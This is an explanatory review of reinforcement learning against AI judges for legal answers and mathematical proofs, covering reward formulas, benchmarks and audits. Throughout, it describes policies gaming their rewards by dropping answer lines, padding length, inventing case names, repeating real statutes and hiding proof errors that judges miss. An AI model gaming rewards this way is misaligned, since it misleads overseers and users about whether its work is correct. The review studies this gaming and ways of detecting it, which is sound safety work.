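$$r = 1.0\,\tilde{c} + 0.7\,\tilde{l} + 0.3\,\tilde{w}$$

Here $\tilde{c}$ is the number of citations, $\tilde{l}$ the number of legal terms and $\tilde{w}$ the number of words. Each is measured in standard deviations from the untrained model's average and capped at 3. The formula does not measure whether the response gives an answer or whether that answer is correct. The researchers instructed the model to finish with a line saying "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", and counted a response without that line as wrong.

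| On 320 new questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Share of responses with the answer line | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| Accuracy when the line is present | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

The missing answer lines account for the whole fall in accuracy. Only about 35 responses still had the line, too few to tell whether the model's legal reasoning had changed. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy among responses with the line fell from 54% to 20%, but the 20% is based on only five responses.

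It is unclear why the answer line disappeared. The model may have learned to avoid committing itself, or it may have run out of space before the last line. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words, but the formula rewarded extra length up to about 308 words. The average response grew from 136 tokens near the start of training to 250 in the second half. Sahoo and Shenk prove that never answering is an optimal policy under their formula if an answer line earns nothing, but we can't determine from the proof which of the two happened. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would help distinguish them. Sahoo and Shenk also trained only one model, in a single run.

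We can infer little from this result about how an AI judge would behave. A judge asked whether a response is correct should detect a missing conclusion. A bias toward legal style would normally be one of several influences on its score, as in the experiments that planted a bias in an AI judge.

Under Sahoo and Shenk's reward formula, a bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1, while the average response late in training scored about 1.0. A bonus for the correct answer might therefore have to exceed roughly 2 points before a short, correct response could compete with a long one that has no answer.

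Sahoo and Shenk used a program to find case names in the trained model's responses to the 84 questions. It found 12, and all of them passed as plausible because each party's name had at least three letters. Passing this test is weak evidence that a case exists. One name, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times. Another, *Bowers v. Hardy*, resembles *Bowers v. Hardwick*. The program shortened some longer names, so a few of the odd-looking ones may be real cases. Sahoo and Shenk recommend rewarding only citations that can be found in a case-law database.

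### Real statutes cited again and again

A database lookup is a much better check, but a policy can exploit it too. Hu and colleagues rewarded their model for the share of its statute citations that were authentic. A program matched each citation in the model's reasoning to the most similar provision in a database of real statutes, then compared the name, number and wording. An answer with no citations scored zero.

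The researchers compared a Qwen3-8B model, which they had already fine-tuned on Chinese legal reasoning, with two versions of it that they trained further. One version kept the authenticity reward throughout training, while the other used the scheduling method described below. Training also rewarded both versions for performance on the legal tasks themselves. The researchers tested all three models on the same Chinese court cases.

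| | Fine-tuned model | Authenticity reward throughout | Scheduled reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity reward | 0.542 | 0.934 | 0.761 |
| Score for applying statutes | 0.667 | 0.669 | 0.681 |
| Citations per response | 3.18 | 12.46 | 4.27 |
| Mentions of each correct, relevant statute | 1.21 | 4.87 | 1.48 |

When the reward was applied throughout training, the model learned to repeat real statutes. A response that cites two real statutes and one invented one earns a reward of 2/3, or 0.67. Mentioning one of the real statutes ten more times raises the reward to 12/13, or 0.92, even though the invented statute is still there. The model's authenticity score rose by 39 points, while its score for applying statutes barely changed.

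Repetition may not explain the whole increase. The averages imply roughly 1.5 false citations per response before this training and 0.8 after it, so the model may also have invented fewer statutes. These figures are rough because an average of shares doesn't give an exact count.

Even if the lookup checks every statute correctly, the total can still reward the wrong thing, as it can with medical rubrics that add up points. Counting each statute once would stop the repetition, but the policy could then add real statutes that are irrelevant to the case.

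#### Retiring a reward when it stops helping

Hu and colleagues left the reward as it was and limited how long it was active. Their method separates primary rewards, which measure performance on the legal tasks, from auxiliary ones, such as format, style or authentic citations. Only one auxiliary reward is active at a time. During training, the method regularly tests the policy on a separate set of cases and records the best score so far, $B$. It retires the auxiliary reward when

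$$B_\tau - B_{\tau-H} < \epsilon$$

where $\tau$ is the latest test, $H$ the number of test intervals to look back over (four in the training run they plot) and $\epsilon$ the smallest improvement that counts. Training then returns to the best checkpoint from the period when that reward was active, and the next auxiliary reward takes its turn.

This greatly reduced the repetition and gave the best score for applying statutes. In the main experiments, which used six auxiliary rewards, the average benchmark score was 0.7786 with the full method and 0.7718 without the return to earlier checkpoints. Keeping all six rewards active gave 0.7671, slightly below the 0.7684 from using the primary rewards alone. These differences are small, and the fine-tuned model already scored 0.7667 before any reinforcement learning.

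The method needs a trustworthy score to decide when a reward has stopped helping, which Hu and colleagues got from court cases with known outcomes. A developer training a model to write legal advice may have no such score, and if an AI judge supplies it, that judge's errors will carry over into the schedule. Two of the six auxiliary rewards came from an AI judge, but the gaming experiment tested only the database lookup.

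### Reasoning checked against what a court decided

The most encouraging result comes from training that gave the AI judge a court's reasoning. Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, built the LEGIT dataset from 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments. The model is given the facts and the claim, then predicts the court's order and explains its reasoning.

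Each judgment becomes a tree of issues. In one case, a family sues an insurer for payment after a death. The main question is whether the company must pay, which depends on whether the contract covers the death. That in turn depends on whether the accident was sudden, fortuitous and external. For each issue the tree records what the parties argued and what the court concluded. An answer can earn 10 points:

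- 5 points for predicting the court's order correctly
- 2 points for coverage, shared equally among the issues below the main claim
- 3 points for reaching the court's conclusion on those issues, also shared equally

The policy was Gemma-3-4B, and the training judge was Gemma-3-27B. Training raised the policy's score from 4.02 to 4.77, close to Gemma-3-27B's own score of 4.82 on the task. A policy rewarded only for the correct order scored 4.31 and predicted fewer orders correctly than the policy trained with the full rubric.

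Gemini-2.0-Flash, a different AI judge from the one used in training, gave these scores, so the gain did not depend on the training judge's own scoring. But Google makes both judges, and they may share weaknesses. Gemini-2.0-Flash had also extracted the issue trees, although the researchers corrected the 300 test cases by hand. Like many of these experiments, this one had only one training run.

The policy became more accurate but covered fewer issues. Lee and colleagues suggest that it learned to avoid subtle issues because a mistake on one can lead to a wrong conclusion further up the tree. The scoring can favor this. If a case has seven issues below the main claim, raising one and getting it wrong still earns 2/7 of a point, or 0.29, while a wrong final order loses 5 points. Raising an issue and getting it wrong therefore increases the expected score only if it lowers the chance of a correct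 order by less than about 6 percentage points.

A lawyer might well object to the omissions, because someone preparing for trial needs to know about arguments the other side could raise, even those that will probably fail. The policy mentioned less in this experiment, where half the points depended on the final order, whereas it mentioned too much in the medical experiments, where the rubric gave points for mentioning things.

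The LEGIT score also leaves out citations. Lee and colleagues found at least 25 Supreme Court cases in their data that stood for the same legal rule, but each judgment cited only one or two of them. An AI judge that compared an answer's citations with those in the judgment would therefore reject many valid citations. A proper check would require access to the cited cases, but Korean judgments are not freely available.

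#### Where lawyers came in

Seven licensed Korean lawyers tested the rubrics in two groups, which separately marked the same 44 answers covering 300 issues. The two groups' scores agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement, and 0.67 is a common minimum). GPT and Gemini judges agreed less closely with the lawyers, scoring between 0.62 and 0.74. Gemma-3-12B scored 0.53, and the 4B version scored 0.20.

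When Gemini-2.0-Flash's grades differed from the lawyers', they were usually too high. It gave credit for issues that the lawyers marked as missing or wrong, because it treated similar legal concepts as the same. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same kind of error in medicine, where AI judges gave credit for a related concept. A policy could learn to exploit this by using legal language vague enough to match several rules.

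The lawyers marked answers from 12 existing models but none from the policy trained on LEGIT, so their marks cannot show how many of the policy's new points they would have accepted.

Hu and colleagues also compared an AI judge, Gemini 3 Pro, with three annotators who had formal legal training. It matched their combined verdict on examples of legal reasoning 84% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro rated the trained model's reasoning as more factually correct than DeepSeek-R1's in 64% of comparisons, up from 16% for the original Qwen3-8B. But Gemini 3 Pro had also supplied two of the rewards during training, so its ratings are weaker evidence than lawyers' grades would be.

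### What expert labels and rubrics can test

Before training, a developer can test a legal judge on pairs of answers where the better answer is already known. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,331 such pairs on Chinese law, for tasks ranging from recalling statutes to drafting indictments. Franzone and colleagues gave their test the same name. For Huang and Zhou's test, annotators with legal expertise wrote a rubric for each task, and rules or an AI judge scored the answers. An annotator then checked each pair.

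The best judge, Claude Opus 4.7, picked the right answer in 86.9% of cases. GPT-4o was right in 74.6%, about the same as LegalOne-8B, a model specialised in law. Giving the judge a reference answer helped much more than legal specialisation. With a reference, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy rose to 91.8% and Qwen3-14B's rose from 77.8% to 86.1%. On writing tasks the effect was mixed, and GPT-4o did slightly worse with a reference. Many different pleadings can be good, so a single reference may mislead the judge.

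Rubrics that the judge wrote for itself did not reliably help. Kimi-K2.5's score fell from 80.7% to 71.8% when it had to write a rubric first. Huang and colleagues think such rubrics tend to list general qualities such as clarity and omit the legal point at issue.

The researchers kept a pair in the benchmark only if the annotator agreed with the automatic verdict, which removed the cases most relevant here, those in which a person had overruled it. In a blind check of 5% of the remaining pairs, people still agreed with the automatic verdict only about 80% of the time, roughly as often as they agreed with each other. The better answers are also a third longer on average, which could make a judge that favours length look more accurate than it is.

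The researchers also tested whether judges that score higher on LegalRewardBench pick better answers. For each question from two other legal benchmarks, ten judges each picked the best of four answers written by Qwen3-4B. The judges' ranking on LegalRewardBench almost exactly matched their ranking by the quality of the answers they picked (rank correlation 0.98). This is good evidence for using the benchmark to choose a judge that will select among answers, but reinforcement learning optimizes answers against a judge far more strongly than picking the best of four does.

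*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) provides rubrics written by legal professionals. It has 500 legal tasks with 9,092 criteria, and 600 finance tasks. All contributors to the legal part hold a law degree. A second expert reviewed each rubric, and in a separate check independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. Some criteria deduct points, for example for discussing a section of the tax code that does not apply.

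On 101 of the tasks, two experts and several AI judges marked the same answers. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, with a macro-F1 of 0.80 compared with 0.81. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.77. A similarly small gap separated the weak judge from the strong one in the medical experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues.

PRBench could also show whether legal training produces the reversal seen on HealthBench. A developer could train a policy on other rubrics, perhaps written by a model, and score each checkpoint on PRBench. PRBench's criteria fall into categories such as legal accuracy, procedural correctness, application of law to the facts and supplemental insight. If the score for supplemental insight rose during training while legal accuracy fell, the training would be rewarding extra material at the expense of accuracy. An AI judge would still have to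 apply the criteria. A developer would also have to check citations separately, because Akyürek and colleagues designed the tasks to be answerable without outside tools.

### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have had lawyers grade a model's answers before and after training against an AI judge. Physicians made this comparison for ResidencyRL, so it is possible in a specialist field. The same comparison in law would need the starting model, several later checkpoints and a set of new cases from one jurisdiction. Lawyers qualified there would compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

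A database could first check which cited authorities exist and whether later decisions or amendments have overtaken them. The lawyers could then judge whether each authority supports the claim, whether the answer misses an important issue and whether they would rely on its conclusion. The training judge would grade the same answers. If its false accepts became more common from one checkpoint to the next, the policy would probably be learning to exploit it. If they stayed level while the lawyers' grades rose, the training would be working.

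Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to a small comparison of answers from before and after training. Lee and colleagues paid their lawyers about $187 an hour for 12.78 hours of marking, or roughly $2,400 for 44 answers marked by two groups. Marking both sets of answers for the same number of cases would cost about twice as much. With only 44 cases, though, the margin of error around an even split of preferences would be about 15 percentage points, so the comparison would detect only a large change.

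## Mathematical proofs: training against a judge that can miss errors

In mathematics, specialists have graded proofs by models trained against AI judges, though mostly after training had finished. A proof must meet a stricter standard than a medical or legal answer. A medical answer that omits one recommendation can still help a patient, but the steps of a proof rely on earlier ones, so a single false step can leave the conclusion without support. Longer proofs have more steps that could be wrong. If each of 30 steps has a 2% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, 45% of proofs contain at least one.

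Some errors in a proof do little damage. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, had experts mark errors in university-level proofs as fatal if they broke the argument and as recoverable if, like a slip in notation, they needed only a small correction. A judge therefore has to find errors and also decide how serious each one is to the argument.

### A proof with one false step

Suppose the problem is to prove that, for positive numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ with $a+b+c=3$,

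$$\frac{1}{1+a^2}+\frac{1}{1+b^2}+\frac{1}{1+c^2}\ \ge\ \frac{3}{2}$$

A policy might write this invented proof:

1. Let $f(x)=\frac{1}{1+x^2}$. Its second derivative is $f''(x)=\frac{6x^2+2}{(1+x^2)^3}$.
2. The second derivative is always positive, so $f$ is convex (its graph curves upwards).
3. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function's values is at least its value at the average. So $\frac{f(a)+f(b)+f(c)}{3}\ge f\!\left(\frac{a+b+c}{3}\right)=f(1)=\frac12$.
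4. Multiplying by 3 gives the result.

The inequality is true, the method is standard, and steps 3 and 4 would follow if step 2 were correct. But the numerator in step 1 should be $6x^2-2$, which is negative when $x$ is below about 0.58. The function isn't convex there, so Jensen's inequality doesn't apply.

The same argument also "proves" false statements, so the flaw is more than a slip in the algebra. If the three numbers added up to 0.9 instead of 3, the argument would show that the sum of the fractions is at least 2.75, but with $a=0.7$ and $b=c=0.1$ that sum is only 2.65. A valid proof needs a different idea. Since $1+a^2\ge 2a$, we have $\frac{1}{1+a^2}=1-\frac{a^2}{1+a^2}\ge 1-\frac a2$, and adding the same inequalities for $a$, $b$ and $c$ gives a lower bound of $3-\frac32=\frac32$.

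A judge that checks quickly might recognise the method, see that the conclusion is correct, and give full marks without recalculating the derivative. Training would then make the whole proof more likely, including the false step. On a hard problem, few other proofs would be correct, so the wrongly accepted proof would also get a large advantage. Asserting that a function is convex is also a habit the policy can use on many problems.

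### DeepSeekMath-V2: rewarding the judge for real errors

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to find such errors without a reference solution. They collected 17,503 contest problems that require proofs and had an earlier DeepSeek model write and revise attempts. Mathematical experts then scored a sample of the attempts, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or gap.

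The judge wrote a critique of each proof and predicted the experts' score. Its reward was

$$R_{\text{format}}\times\left(1-|s'-s|\right)$$

where $s$ is the experts' score, $s'$ is the judge's prediction, and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the critique has the required form and 0 otherwise.

This reward depends on the judge's score but not on its reasons. A judge could give the proof above a 0 for never using the condition $a+b+c=3$. Step 3 does use the condition, but the judge still earns the full reward because its score matches the experts'. Such a judge has learned to recognise bad proofs without learning to find their errors.

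To close this gap, Shao and colleagues had experts grade the critiques themselves, again with 0, 0.5 or 1. The grade depended on whether the errors in the critique existed and whether they justified the score. The researchers then trained a second judge, which they call a meta-verifier, to predict these grades. They multiplied the first judge's reward by the meta-verifier's grade:

$$R_V=R_{\text{format}}\times\left(1-|s'-s|\right)\times R_{\text{meta}}$$

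If the meta-verifier recognises the invented complaint and grades it 0, the judge's reward drops from 1 to 0.

On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average grade for the quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The judge had trained to raise these grades, so mathematicians might see a smaller improvement. The judge's accuracy in predicting scores stayed the same, which is a significant limit because the policy receives the judge's score for its proof. Better critiques still help a person or a model revise a proof or decide whether an objection is real.

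#### Training the proof writer

The policy had to write a proof and then a critique of it, with a score. If the judge gives the proof a score of $s$, the policy gives itself $s'$, and the meta-verification grade for the self-critique is $m$, the reward for a correctly formatted answer is

$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,\left(1-|s'-s|\right)m$$

The table shows the reward in five cases, assuming that the self-critique gets full marks wherever that grade matters.

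| Proof | Judge's score | Policy's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Fatal error, which the judge finds | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fatal error, which the judge finds | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatal error, which the judge misses | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Fatal error, which the judge misses | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

Shao and colleagues designed the formula to reward a policy for admitting its errors, but it does so only when the judge also finds them. When the judge misses an error, the policy loses 0.24 in reward by pointing it out. Self-criticism therefore does not protect against errors the judge consistently misses, and may even teach the policy to overlook them.

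#### Labels without annotators

Training alternated between the judge and the policy. As the policy improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the judge needed new labelled proofs to keep up. At first, experts labelled them with the help of several AI critiques per proof. For the last two rounds, an automatic procedure replaced the experts entirely:

1. The judge writes several independent critiques of a proof.
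2. For each critique that reports an error, the model makes several meta-verification assessments. The critique counts as valid if a majority of them confirm it.
3. If enough valid critiques give the lowest score that any critique gave, that score becomes the label.
4. If no critique contains a valid objection, the label is 1. The procedure discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

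The procedure assumes, reasonably, that more attempts are more likely to find a real error and that checking an objection is easier than finding one. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks showed the labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they give no figure. The danger is in the fourth step. If the judge never detects false claims of convexity, every proof that depends on such a claim is labeled 1, and the next version of the judge is trained on that label. Extra critiques help only with errors that the judge sometimes finds.

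#### Which results mathematicians graded

Experts graded the best-known results, while the system's own judge graded the rest.

| Test | Graded by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025, 6 problems | Experts | 5 solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024, 6 problems | Experts | 4 solved, partial credit on another |
| Putnam 2024 (US and Canadian undergraduates), 12 problems | Experts | 118 of 120 points |
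| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Experts | Ahead of Google DeepMind's DeepThink (IMO Gold) on the basic half, behind it on the advanced half |
| 91 in-house problems | The system's judge | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every subject |
| IMO shortlist 2024, 31 problems | The system's judge | Scores rose as the policy revised its proofs |

The highest human score in that Putnam competition was 90, so training against an AI judge didn't prevent the policy from learning to write valid proofs. But the three competition results came from an extensive search. The system started with 64 proofs per problem, wrote 64 critiques of each, and revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 critiques. Experts saw only the highest-scoring proof. Their grades don't show how often the judge wrongly rewarded ordinary attempts during training, or whether such errors became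 more common.

The search provides some evidence about the judge. The proofs of all fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and when a problem remained unsolved, the model typically identified the real faults in its proof. The comparison on in-house problems is much weaker evidence, because DeepSeekMath-V2 was trained to score well with the judge that graded it and the competing models weren't.

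### QED-Nano: a small policy and a small judge

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, trained a policy with 4 billion parameters to write olympiad proofs. They first trained it to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, which has 685 billion parameters, and then trained it with GRPO. The training judge was GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the same family as the strong judge in the medical experiments.

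Gemini 3 Pro wrote a grading scheme for each problem, with scores from 0 to 7. Each scheme awards points for intermediate results, lists claims that earn nothing, and sets caps on the score. In one geometry problem, a proof that assumes a key relationship between two points without proving it gets at most 3 points, even if the rest is correct. Such caps address a weakness of the medical rubrics, where meeting easy criteria could make up for missing a critical one. The caps work only if the judge detects that the key step is unproven.

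#### How the researchers chose the judge

Qu and colleagues compared judges by the errors that affect GRPO training. They subtracted the average score for all proofs of the same problem from each proof's score, then measured how far the result was from the reference judge's. A judge that scores every proof one point higher than the reference judge therefore has an error of zero.

| Judge | Reference grades | Average error in points |
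|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B with the best of five prompts | Humans | 1.21 |
| GPT-OSS-20B with the worst of five prompts | Humans | 1.57 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | Gemini 3 Pro | 1.19 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | Gemini 3 Pro | 1.17 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium reasoning | Gemini 3 Pro | 1.16 |

The human grades covered 438 solutions to 22 problems. The comparison with Gemini 3 Pro used 60 training problems. The researchers chose the faster judge because one six times as large was hardly more accurate. Providing a reference solution slightly increased the errors of all three judges, whereas references usually helped on the legal benchmark.

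The choice was reasonable, but the test compared different judges only with another AI judge, and used humans only to compare prompts. A judge with a low average error can also still overrate a particular kind of wrong proof. The test solutions came from models that hadn't yet been trained against the judge, and the medical experiments showed how much the difference between two judges can grow once training begins.

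#### What training added

Gemini 3 Pro also graded the final proofs. On IMO-ProofBench, the original model scored 20.4%. Imitation training raised the score to 39.5%, and reinforcement learning raised it only to 40.0% in the finished QED-Nano. On ProofBench, another set of problems, the scores at the same stages were 19.5%, 33.3% and 44.9%, so reinforcement learning added 11.6 points.

A third test, IMO-AnswerBench, doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a proof. It consists of problems with definite answers, which QED-Nano didn't train on. Reinforcement learning raised the score from 57.5% to 67.5%, so the policy had learned some real mathematics, although a correct answer doesn't guarantee a correct proof.

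#### What a human reader found

An experienced evaluator from the team read proofs for 14 problems. The published comments cover 28 attempts by QED-Nano and 10 by two other models. Half of the QED-Nano attempts used a procedure that lets the model check and revise its work many times. The evaluator found no clear evidence of reward hacking against the Gemini 3 Pro judge and agreed with it on most problems, although the judge was occasionally a little more generous.

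This is reassuring about the published scores but is weaker evidence about the training reward, because Gemini 3 Pro was not the training judge. The policy was trained against GPT-OSS-20B, and a direct test would have compared that judge's marks with the evaluator's on the same proofs. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the grading schemes for training, so it wasn't a fully independent examiner.

The largest disagreement was over a geometry problem from the 2025 IMO. The judge accepted QED-Nano's revised solution in full, and the evaluator gave it 0. The solution used the letter $D$ first for a point and then for a constant, contained a wrong formula, and skipped a long calculation described as straightforward. Qu and colleagues don't regard this as deliberate reward hacking, since other models often tried similar approaches. But even without deliberate reward hacking, training can reinforce a proof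 that hides an error in a long calculation.

Long calculations were also hard for the human evaluator to check. The evaluator gave another geometry proof 7 out of 7 and wrote that, given its complexity, they would simply trust the AI judge. Their agreement with the judge therefore isn't independent evidence that the proof is correct.

In a third case, the revised solution mislabeled a first derivative as the second, then applied Jensen's inequality to a function that isn't convex. The evaluator gave it 0, compared with 6 for QED-Nano's unrevised proof. According to the comment, the verifier apparently missed the error. "Verifier" here probably refers to the model's own checks during revision, because the paper reports only one large disagreement with Gemini 3 Pro.

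For five of the problems, the evaluator also graded the original model. It earned 10 of 35 points, and QED-Nano without repeated revision earned 12. Five problems are far too few to measure the effect of training, especially since one of QED-Nano's attempts got stuck in a loop on a problem that the original model solved. With repeated revision QED-Nano earned 34, but the original model didn't get the same help. (The next section discusses a human audit of another proof judge, ProofVerifier.)

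### How often AI judges accept invalid proofs

Kong and colleagues tested judges on 888 AI-generated proofs that experts with doctoral-level training had checked step by step. They also measured how often a judge rejected an invalid proof for roughly the right reasons, using another AI model to compare the judge's critique with the experts' analysis.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reasons |
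|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 26.7% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 51.0% | 39.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 61.3% | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 35.0% |

GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs, but only 55.1% for the right reasons. The difference supports the concern behind meta-verification that a judge can often give the correct verdict without finding the fatal error.

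These rates are probably worse than a developer would see on a random sample, because Kong and colleagues removed proofs that were easy to judge and kept plausible ones. But a policy in training also tends to produce plausible proofs, because the judge stops rewarding the obviously bad ones.

All five judges accept valid proofs more often than invalid ones. That would be enough if their errors were random, but the invalid proofs they accept have features in common. Of the 112 invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, 66% contained reasoning errors, such as unjustified leaps or false claims, and 22% were incomplete or otherwise badly structured. GPT-5.5 accepted these proofs even though it was the best proof writer in the study and rarely left its own proofs incomplete.

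#### Planted errors in olympiad solutions

For another test, reported in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues inserted subtle mistakes into correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), so they knew where the errors were. Each mistake corresponded to a deduction in the official-style marking scheme. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7.

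The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The two experts reached 0.76, with 85% of their grades within one point of each other. With ordinary prompting, every AI judge stayed below 0.70, even when given a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without the solution and scheme, the best judge reached 0.53.

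The direction of the errors matters for training because a judge that grades too generously can give a flawed solution the same grade as a correct one. In a closer comparison of four models that had the reference solution and the marking scheme, three gave grades that were too high. One of these, Gemini 3 Pro, which graded QED-Nano's proofs, gave between 1.35 and 1.78 points too many on average, depending on the prompt. The fourth model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, graded too harshly.

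Taking the most common of 16 grades hardly helped Gemini 3 Pro. Ospanov and colleagues instead had a model argue for each possible grade and then repeatedly assess the arguments. This raised Gemini's agreement with the experts from 0.45 to 0.63 and cut its excess from 1.35 points to 0.34. The method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme. The study is also small, and errors that people plant may differ from those that a policy learns to make.

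### Accepting a proof only when every check passes

A majority vote among repeated checks works badly for proofs because one check may find a fatal error that all the others miss. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead reject a proof if any check finds a flaw. In their most effective version, the judge first reads the whole proof, then examines each half closely, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error.

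The test used 1,000 human-graded olympiad solutions, with only those given full marks counted as correct. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the share of invalid proofs rejected rose from about 66% to 82%. The share of valid proofs accepted fell from 92% to 85%, so false rejections nearly doubled.

Kong and colleagues used a simpler rule for a 35-billion-parameter judge they had trained on expert annotations. The judge reads each proof eight times, and the proof passes only if the judge accepts it every time. On 94 proofs kept out of training, this rule cut the share of invalid proofs accepted from 23.0% to 15.0% and the share of valid proofs accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%.

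That is a good trade-off, but the results also show how similar the eight readings were. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one in 100,000 invalid proofs and only 19% of valid proofs would have passed all eight. In fact, 15% of invalid proofs and 79% of valid ones passed. Most of the remaining false accepts must therefore be proofs that the judge accepts almost every time, and a policy can learn to exploit these persistent errors.

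The rule's benefit also depends on what share of the policy's proofs are correct. At these rates, if half are valid, unanimity reduces the invalid share of rewarded proofs from 22% to 16%. If only 2% are valid, it reduces the invalid share from 93% to 90%. Neither group used unanimous checking to train a proof writer in these experiments, so its effect on training is an inference.

#### When the judge is right and the annotators are wrong

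The number of valid proofs wrongly rejected depends on the judge. Huang and colleagues examined valid proofs that their method had rejected to see whether the judge's objections were real.

| Judge | Real critical error | Minor error | No real error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

In 27 of the 50 supposed false rejects by the three stronger judges, the judge had found a critical error that the human graders missed. The researchers were reviewing their own method, so an independent check would be valuable. But mathematicians can often settle such a disagreement by reading the objection, which is harder in medicine when two physicians disagree about a borderline answer. For the weakest judge, nearly all the objections were baseless, so requiring it to pass a proof several times would mainly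 discard good proofs.

Strong judges make a different mistake by being too strict. In the tests by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them over matters such as conventional omissions or choices of notation. A policy could learn to avoid these rejections by explaining more steps, which would probably make its proofs longer. Longer proofs are a less serious problem than false ones, but they give readers more to check.

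### What a formal checker settles

A proof assistant such as Lean would not accept the false derivative in the invented proof. Once the theorem and its proof are written in Lean's formal language, the program checks every step by fixed rules, so a confident tone or a familiar method makes no difference. Using this check as the reward would remove false accepts caused by a judge overlooking a gap, provided that the checker works correctly and the proof introduces no extra assumptions.

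A person who understands the original problem still has to compare it with the formal theorem, because the checker verifies only the proof. Suppose a translation of the problem above makes $a$, $b$ and $c$ positive whole numbers. The only such numbers that add up to 3 are 1, 1 and 1, and for them the sum in the inequality is exactly $\frac32$. Lean would correctly accept a one-line proof of this trivial statement, and the policy would earn the full reward without proving the inequality for real numbers.

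A formal check can also reward a flawed proof if the policy writes in ordinary language and another model translates the proof into Lean. The translator might replace the false convexity argument with the valid one based on $1+a^2\ge 2a$. Lean would then accept the translator's proof, and training would reinforce the policy's flawed one. Having the policy write the formal proof itself avoids this, but then training no longer teaches it to write proofs for people.

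A failed translation doesn't show the original proof is wrong. The translator may not be skilled enough, or the formal library may lack a definition the proof needs. Treating every failure as a rejection would keep the policy from learning in fields of mathematics that are hard to formalise.

Translation also takes a lot of compute. Huang and colleagues cite the Hilbert system, which needs hundreds of model calls and millions of tokens on average to solve one Putnam problem formally. Checking prose with AI judges can take a lot of compute too, since the search used for DeepSeekMath-V2 makes at least thousands of calls for an IMO-level problem. Huang and colleagues expect AI judges of prose to eventually become reliable enough for most practical purposes, and they note that human mathematics has not always depended on complete rigour. In training, though, even rare mistakes matter if the judge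 makes them consistently.

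## Auditing a reward judge with a panel of specialists

Medicine and law have no equivalent of Lean that can check a whole answer. To find out whether an AI judge rewards the right things there, a developer needs specialists to read the outputs it rewards. The result depends on which outputs they read, what they know about each one and how the developer combines their verdicts. A workable order is:

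1. Save checkpoints throughout training, and have each one answer the same new prompts, along with the untrained model.
2. Have the training judge score the answers. From each checkpoint, draw one random sample from the highest-scoring tenth of the rewarded outputs and another from the rest. Add a smaller sample of outputs that the judge refused, to look for false rejects.
3. Remove the checkpoint's name and the judge's score, and shuffle the outputs from all checkpoints together.
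4. Give each output to at least two specialists who work separately. Each decides whether the answer as a whole is acceptable and writes down why.
5. For some prompts, show specialists the trained and untrained models' answers side by side, in random order, and ask which is better.
6. Only then show the rubric and have the specialists mark each criterion.
7. Send every split verdict to another specialist, who doesn't know the judge's score either. Keep the original verdicts.
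8. For each checkpoint, calculate what share of the rewarded outputs the specialists rejected.

### Choosing the outputs

The outputs have to come from the policy in training because its mistakes change as it learns what the judge accepts. They also have to come from several checkpoints because the damage can come early. In the medical runs of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, most of the decline happened in the first 50 of 300 steps.

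The highest-reward outputs deserve extra attention because exploits of the judge tend to be among them. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a similar practice without specialists. The researchers trained a model in 147 environments (simulated tasks that return a reward). For the three best sessions in each environment, they reconstructed what the model had produced and checked what it actually did. They also looked for many sessions with exactly the same score, which usually meant that the model could earn that score by giving the same answer every time.

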